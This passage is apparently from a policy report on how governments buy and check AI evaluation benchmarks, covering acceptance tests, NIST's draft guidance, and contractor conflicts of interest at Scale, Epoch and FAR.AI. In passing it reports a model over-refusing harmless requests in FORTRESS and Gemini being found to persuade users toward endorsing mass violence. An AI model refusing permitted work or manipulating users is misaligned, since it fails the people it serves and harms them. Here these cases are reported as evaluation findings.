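The buyer has the most leverage before the final payment, so the contract should make that payment depend on tests whose pass marks both sides agree on at the start. Under a CRADA there is no payment to withhold, so the tests would have to go into the research plan instead.

Blind re-answering is the most direct check for wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. The buyer picks 200 of the 600 items at random and has experts who had no part in the project answer them without seeing the key. Whenever an expert disagrees with the key, another expert reads the arguments for both answers and decides whether the item is faulty. This second step is essential on hard tests. Virologists averaged only 22 percent on SecureBio's virology test, so most of the disagreements there could be the reviewers' mistakes.

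The contract might allow up to five faulty items in the 200-item sample. If the reviewers catch every fault in the sample, this rule would reject a benchmark with 30 faulty items in total about 97 percent of the time and accept one with 12 about 82 percent of the time. A stricter rule would catch more bad benchmarks but also reject more good ones. At half an hour per item and $100 an hour, the first round of review would cost $10,000, or about 3 percent of SecureBio's first order from NIST.

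The contractor should also deliver every model's result on every question. The buyer can then count the questions that the best models always get right and look for questions that strong models miss more often than weak ones. Those questions often have a wrong answer key. With about 30 models, the number Scale ran on DualChem, this check can only help choose questions for review. If a question had no relation to ability, its correlation with ability would still fall below −0.36 about once in 40 times by chance. Models trained on similar data also make similar mistakes, so 30 models provide less evidence than 30 unrelated ones would.

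For tests of agents, the buyer also needs the transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and tool-use faults, among other problems. Some transcripts were dozens of pages long, so nobody could read them all closely. NIST recommends having several AI models flag suspicious passages for people to check, starting with instructions that make the models flag too much. The models flagged more reliably when CAISI gave them the intended solution, so a contract should require the builder to supply a machine-readable solution for every task.

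The buyer can also try to break the benchmark. Steunebrink recommends control submissions, which are answers whose correct score the tester already knows. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and the reference solution should get full marks. No agent should pass an impossible version of a task. These checks take a programmer a few days and require no knowledge of chemistry or biology.

Next, a second team should run the benchmark using only the written documentation. In the 67 percent example, if the builders and the second team each ran the whole benchmark five times on the same model, their averages would seldom differ by more than 1.7 points by chance alone. A gap of five points would suggest that the documentation leaves something out, such as how to count refusals.

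Finally, the contract should set a date for renewing the benchmark, perhaps after 12 months, or sooner if a model scores above 85 percent. This trigger has to be lower than the highest score the answer key allows. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model scores 90 percent, so a trigger at 95 would never go off. An annual check would also catch failures like OSWorld's. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argues that open-source tests are easier to update because more people can examine them and build on them. Hugging Face, which published the argument on its blog, hosts such tests, but the point is fair. A testing body that keeps its items secret has to pay for maintenance that outsiders might otherwise do for free.

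### How the tests compare with NIST's draft guidance

NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers some of the same topics. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), NIST asks evaluators to write down what they want to measure, record whether a benchmark measures it directly or only by proxy, and report uncertainty. The draft also treats internet access as a particularly important decision.

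The draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each item, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Both practices would help a buyer check a contractor's work. In their comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers said they would require several attempts at each item, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their study of 14 models, which ran each task five times, reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily.

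NIST took comments on its draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. The closest finished document is the International Network's guide. The network built on the NIST draft and completed the guide in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network advises evaluators to inspect items by hand where possible, check that there are enough items to detect the differences of interest, and watch for saturation.

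The main readers of both documents are evaluators who use existing benchmarks and can replace a bad one. A buyer who has commissioned the only test of its kind cannot do that and needs the contractor to repair it. Having outside experts re-answer the questions blind is more demanding than inspecting them by hand. Unlike voluntary guidance, a renewal date creates an obligation. A contract that cites AI 800-2 should name the January 2026 draft, since a final version could change the contractor's duties midway through the work.

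### Buyers without in-house experts

A testing body with no chemists can still do much of this. Its engineers can compute item statistics, submit empty answers and have a second team repeat the test. They can also estimate how many faults the reviewers have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faulty items and another, working separately, finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15, of which the two reviewers together have found 14. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of fault, as people with the same training often do.

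The body can hire a reviewer with subject knowledge. UK AISI did something similar when it hired SaferAI to review its risk assessment methods. The notice from DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial (2025), DSIT's purchasing team, describes the work only by its title. The institute does not appear to have published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell what SaferAI criticised or whether the institute changed anything.

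At £100 an hour, the price of about £63,500 would pay for some 635 hours of work, enough for experts to answer every question twice in a benchmark of 600 half-hour questions. The price is also only 1.3 percent of the maximum value of the institute's contract with Rethink Priorities, so a testing body that can pay for a large benchmark can afford to have someone else check it.

But the SaferAI contract covered the institute's own methods, whereas a review of a delivered benchmark may start a dispute with the contractor. If the reviewer calls 40 items faulty and the contractor defends 30 of them, someone at the testing body has to decide who is right. An official without the relevant training could send the disputed items to a third expert, or remove them and accept a smaller benchmark. Removing them is cheap, but it may take out the hardest questions, since experts are most likely to disagree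 on those. RAND found in biology that the hardest questions can be the ones that still distinguish the best models.

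## Conflicts of interest and dependence on contractors

A contractor can bias a benchmark even if all its answers are correct, through the choice of questions and the definition of success. Many of the organisations that can build AI evaluations sell services to developers, hope for more government work, or depend on grants from people who already think AI is dangerous. Each of these ties is a conflict of interest because it gives the contractor a reason to prefer one result. Proving bias would require evidence that the contractor acted on that reason. The public evidence on Scale AI, Epoch AI and two nonprofits working for the AI Office shows conflicts of interest but does not show that anyone distorted a test.

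### How a contractor could tilt a test

A biased builder could favour one developer without falsifying anything, through design choices that look like ordinary judgement. In FORTRESS, Scale's benchmark of safeguards, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on harmful requests but refused too many harmless ones, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite. Leaving out the harmless requests would have favoured Claude, and giving them more weight would have favoured Gemini.

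Contractors can also have reasons to understate or overstate danger. A contractor that sells data or tests to a developer, or is partly owned by one, may want to spare that developer an embarrassing result. A contractor hoping for another government order has a reason to find enough danger to justify a further test. A nonprofit whose donors fear a catastrophe may raise money more easily after an alarming result than after a reassuring one.

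Turning down developers' money removes only some of this pressure. METR relies on donations, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free tokens, the units in which they charge for use, and access to their models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of her examples was that METR accepted donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened these rules.

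Evaluators can rely less on free access than on a grant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources that evaluations need, treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts. It treats a provider's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

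### Scale AI and Meta

Scale became known for supplying developers with labelled training data. It also builds testing systems for companies and governments. In June 2025 Meta, which trains its own models, paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale. The shares were non-voting, but Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Reuters reported soon afterwards that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to move its work to other suppliers. Rival developers worried that Meta might learn about their research through Scale.

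The American testing body announced its research agreement with Scale four months before Meta invested in the company. Officials can now use DualChem, the first product of that agreement, to grade models made by Meta (Scale's largest shareholder), Meta's rivals and Scale's own customers.

A developer could benefit from hiring the same contractor that writes a government's secret test, even if no one leaks the questions. A company that employs chemists to write the test questions may also employ them to write training data for the developer. They would probably return to the same reactions and kinds of mistake, and the developer's next model would score higher on the test. A ban on sharing test items would not prevent this, so the government would have to require separate teams, or at least a gap of some months before anyone moved from one kind of work to the other.

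Under the agreement, developers would also be able to have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*. A developer could therefore withhold a bad result from the government. Scale presented the arrangement as a way to spare the government from building its own testing system.

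Developers have even more influence when they choose and pay the organisations that certify them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this practice in recent American state laws. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the market for credit ratings before 2008. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient.

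Scale also wants more government work. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company hoped DualChem would be a first step toward building up the government's testing capability and could serve as a "blueprint" for such collaborations.

This is a serious conflict of interest. Nothing public suggests that Scale favoured anyone, and its finding that models usually answered the questions they had flagged reflects badly on the industry that buys its data. The finding is weaker evidence that Scale did not favour its government partner, because it also makes a good case for more tests like DualChem.

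The testing body could check the scores for favouritism, but it would detect only a large effect. Suppose it predicts each model's score from the model's results on other chemistry tests, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of five points. If three of the 30 models belong to the contractor's owner, their average error has a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points. An advantage of less than about six points could therefore be due to chance. In practice this threshold would be higher, because one company's models tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

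### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of them, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. In a new version of its paper, released at about the same time, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to a forum post, the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems were still unaware of OpenAI's role.

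Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to that post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing who the funder was, or that OpenAI had access to much of the data. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

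Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and it had done so inconsistently.

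One contributor objected that nobody could check even a written promise not to train on the problems. Others pointed out that OpenAI could gain a great deal without training on them. A company that holds the whole test can run it on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever methods raise the score, whereas a competitor that must ask Epoch for results gets only occasional feedback. Some of the mathematicians had thought they were helping to warn the world about powerful AI, and might not have taken part if they had known a developer would use their work this way.

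Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished the withheld set and tested the model independently. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The lower score therefore does not prove that OpenAI misused its access.

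The withheld set is a limited safeguard. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its scores on the 50 withheld problems and the 250 others could differ by about 13 percentage points by chance alone, so a smaller unfair advantage would be hard to detect. OpenAI also has the statements of the 50 problems and could try to solve them itself. Epoch's other promise, to tell contributors about funding and access before they start, would have prevented most of the anger but does not make the score more reliable.

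No government had bought such a test, but the price was probably not the reason. A commenter on the post found job advertisements that seemed to be for the project, offering $300 to $1,000 a problem and a project leader's salary of $200,000 a year for seven months. At those rates, 300 problems and the leader's salary would cost about $210,000 to $420,000, before other staff and overheads. NIST's first order from SecureBio was worth about $332,000. A testing body could have afforded such a benchmark and kept the answers from every developer.

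### Philanthropic grants for the AI Office's tests

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge granted FAR.AI $500,000 for its manipulation tests and Apart Research $200,000 for its task force. Founders Pledge said the nonprofits helping the AI Office needed money before the August deadline.

The AI Office originally valued its contract for harmful manipulation at €1.2 million, or €400,000 a year for three years. The grant to FAR.AI, which is only a subcontractor on that contract, was worth about €430,000 at mid-2025 exchange rates, more than the contract's average annual value. The two grants together equal half the contract's total value.

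This suggests that the contract price covers only part of what good tests of manipulation cost. The grants might also pay for work beyond the contract, or have covered months when the nonprofits had to hire people before receiving the office's payments. But if the price is too low, only organisations with donors can afford to do the work well. A small company without donors would have to lose money, test less thoroughly or decline to bid.

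The office itself had put manipulation on its list a year before these grants, but the donor influenced which of the listed subjects got extra money. Founders Pledge emphasised that Google was the only major developer that formally tracked manipulation in its published safety framework. A funder more worried about discrimination might have supported the lot on sociotechnical risks instead, and the office would have had better evidence on a different part of the law.

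Founders Pledge also has a stake in the debate over these institutions. In the same round, it gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and publicity to defend Britain's work on AI safety, including UK AISI. It was therefore paying people to build a regulator's tests and to argue that governments should keep such bodies, and an alarming result would help both efforts.

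FAR.AI does not depend on this donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) puts its funding commitments for 2025 at more than $30 million, so the grant is less than 2 percent of the total. FAR.AI's principal supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A donor can therefore have both a view on AI risk and a financial stake in one of the companies being tested.

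Some evidence suggests that FAR.AI's tests find real faults. According to Founders Pledge, an earlier FAR.AI test found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI reported this to Google, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Google probably wouldn't have done this if it thought the problem existed only in FAR.AI's scoring.

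### What procurement rules cover

American rules on organisational conflicts of interest cover three situations. A company may have helped to write the requirements for a contract it then wants to win. It may have learned confidential information in one job that gives it an unfair advantage in bidding for another. Or its other business may impair its objectivity, for instance if it would be assessing its own products or a customer's. The contracting officer must identify such conflicts before awarding a contract and then avoid, reduce or formally waive them.

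Scale's position is close to a textbook example of impaired objectivity, but these rules apply to purchases, and Scale works under a CRADA. The law on CRADAs requires agencies to consider conflicts among their own employees and leaves the partner's commercial ties to be negotiated. NIST could have written equivalent protections into the agreement, but its full terms do not appear to be public.

Under a separate American rule, only officials may do certain work, such as setting policy and making binding decisions for the government. Contractors may gather evidence and give advice, but agencies must supervise them more closely when the advice comes near a decision. The rule clearly allows contractors to build benchmarks. It also fits Fenkell's view that the government must analyse the results and decide policy. However, a contractor that sets a benchmark's pass mark can influence the decision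 without formally making it.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires departments to look for conflicts of interest and deal with them. It mainly covers people who act for the buyer, such as officials, ministers and hired advisers. It would apply if a consultant helped DSIT design a competition in which the consultant's employer was bidding. It does not require departments to check who owns a bidder or which developers the bidder serves. The government's standard contract terms partly fill this gap by requiring suppliers to prevent and report conflicts.

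The EU's Financial Regulation lets an institution reject a bidder whose other professional interests could harm the work, and requires it to ask for an explanation when a price seems abnormally low. The rule on low prices matters where donors subsidise a contractor. In 2020 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for hiring BlackRock, an investment company, to study environmental rules for banks without examining its interests closely enough. BlackRock had bid about half the maximum price, and the Ombudsman thought the low bid could look like an attempt to gain influence.

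Founders Pledge made its grants months after bidding for the AI Office's tender had closed, so a check on prices could not have revealed them. The Commission's rules for the experts it appoints to evaluate models have a different gap, because they cover an expert's contracts with developers but money can also arrive indirectly. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which make up half of the AI Office's six-member CBRN consortium. The Forum is the large developers' industry association, and developers have contributed to the fund. A grant from the fund might not count as a contract with a developer, although experts must also declare their other interests.

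The table shows whether each rule would cover the conflict if the organisation bid for a contract under it. The last row applies the conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published for evaluators who work inside developers.

| Rule | Scale: a developer is owner and customer | Epoch: a developer paid and holds the answers | FAR.AI and Apart: a donor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
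| US conflict-of-interest rules | Yes | Yes, if the bidder reveals the arrangement | Perhaps, since they were not written with donors in mind |
| US rule on work reserved for officials | No | No | No |
| UK Procurement Act | No, unless the bidder also advises the buyer | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| EU Financial Regulation | Probably | Probably | Only if the price looks too low or the donor's interests affect the work |
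| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Yes | Yes, for tests of OpenAI's models | No |

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standards

The nonprofit Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its rule that people should not evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family directly own shares.

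The AI Evaluator Forum's later conditions for evaluators inside developers, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), are stricter about organisations. Under them, developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and the organisation's pay must not depend on what it finds. Scale would fail because it sells to developers, even if Meta's non-voting shares were not counted against it. The Founders Pledge grants would not disqualify FAR.AI or Apart, because the conditions do not limit donations from people with a view on AI risk.

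Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks AEF-1 is far too lenient. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose partial ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle.

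Several of these gaps would matter for a government contract. An earlier article, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes overlapping donors, board members and careers among the Forum's twelve members. The chief executive of one member, for example, had worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic funder. Such overlaps are a reason for strict rules, but they are not evidence that a particular evaluation was wrong. Contractors also help write the rules. Seth Donoughe, one of SecureBio's directors, co-wrote AEF-1.

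AEF-1's rule on shares relies on recusal, which suits people who run tests better than people who build them. An evaluator with shares in Google can leave the testing of Gemini to a colleague, but a benchmark writer cannot step aside for one company, because the same questions will be used to grade every company's models. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that the boundary between developing and conducting evaluations is sometimes blurred, which makes recusal harder still. Builders would benefit more from having a second contractor with different ties review their rubrics and list of discarded questions.

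A ban on all ties would exclude many of the best people. In its March 2025 notice, NIST asked for contractors that had already assessed the most advanced models, and many people with that experience got it by working for developers or with their permission. The argument that specialists necessarily work across the field is therefore largely right, but it justifies allowing some ties, not hiding them. It is also much weaker for a contractor's owner than for its former employees. A buyer can ask for a list of owners, developer contracts and large donors, updated whenever one changes, without shrinking the pool of specialists.

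### A few suppliers for several governments

The pool of contractors is small. Like SecureBio and SaferAI, METR works with more than one testing body. It partners with UK AISI, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives the AI Office technical assistance. Open Philanthropy noted that the British and American institutes had used some of the same outside tests, including LAB-Bench for biology, Cybench for hacking and METR's tasks. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund some of these tests and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, is also one of FAR.AI's main supporters.

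Governments that hire the same supplier risk missing the same problems. Suppose any one team has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a dangerous skill. If two governments hire the same team, both will miss the skill 20 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if they hire independent teams. In practice, different teams are never fully independent. Kalkar and colleagues describe evaluators and developers' staff who know each other socially and think alike about AI risk, and they warn of a "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations and want governments to pay more attention to everyday harms, so they would gain from a broader market, but their description fits the list of suppliers.

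Sharing suppliers makes results easier to compare. If SecureBio writes similar virology questions for Washington and Brussels, officials can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the test. Governments can get much of this benefit without sharing suppliers by agreeing on 50 common questions and commissioning the rest separately, or by reporting results in a common format. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group to which Founders Pledge gave $63,000, has built such a format, and CAISI has adopted it.

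Multiple awards can also reduce a buyer's dependence on one contractor, but by less than the number of awards suggests. NIST signed five agreements for chemistry and biology, but the only order on public record went to SecureBio. If no other agreement holder can write virology tests of the same quality, NIST has only one supplier for them. The AI Office's tender covered six subjects, and a specialist in cyber offence cannot take over the work on manipulation. A buyer has an alternative only if a second contractor can take over the first one's benchmark. For that, the buyer needs the right to share the benchmark and documentation good enough to rebuild the scoring.

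### When a contract or grant ends

The buyer also needs its own staff who understand the test. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by government institutes and distinguished setting the framework (what counts as harm, which metrics and graders to use) from contributing tasks within it. They give the AI Office as an example of a participant that ran tests others had designed. An office in that position can produce a score but will struggle to change the test when a new model behaves unexpectedly. It could learn more by having a staff member work alongside the contractor's team as they draft the rubrics.

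Protecting independence can make this loss of knowledge worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends considering rotation of evaluators, because people who keep returning to the same company can become too comfortable with it. But each rotation also removes someone who remembers why an earlier result looked odd. A testing body could rotate the people who run the tests at a developer while keeping the same staff to maintain the tests.

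Apart's task force was due to finish before August 2026, so its members might have moved on just as the AI Office began enforcing the law and needed to know how they had made their measurements. Donor funding can end more abruptly than a contract. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund, a large source of money for AI safety research, closed within days. A government whose contractors rely on the same few donors could lose several contractors at once, even if it had paid them everything it owed.

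Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would start. That would probably bring in steadier money, but the developers' association would be arranging to pay their examiners. Kalkar and colleagues would also charge developers, but a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. They cite American drug regulation, in which companies have paid fees toward the review of their products since 1992. With compulsory fees like these, a testing body could pay the full cost of its tests without relying on donors.
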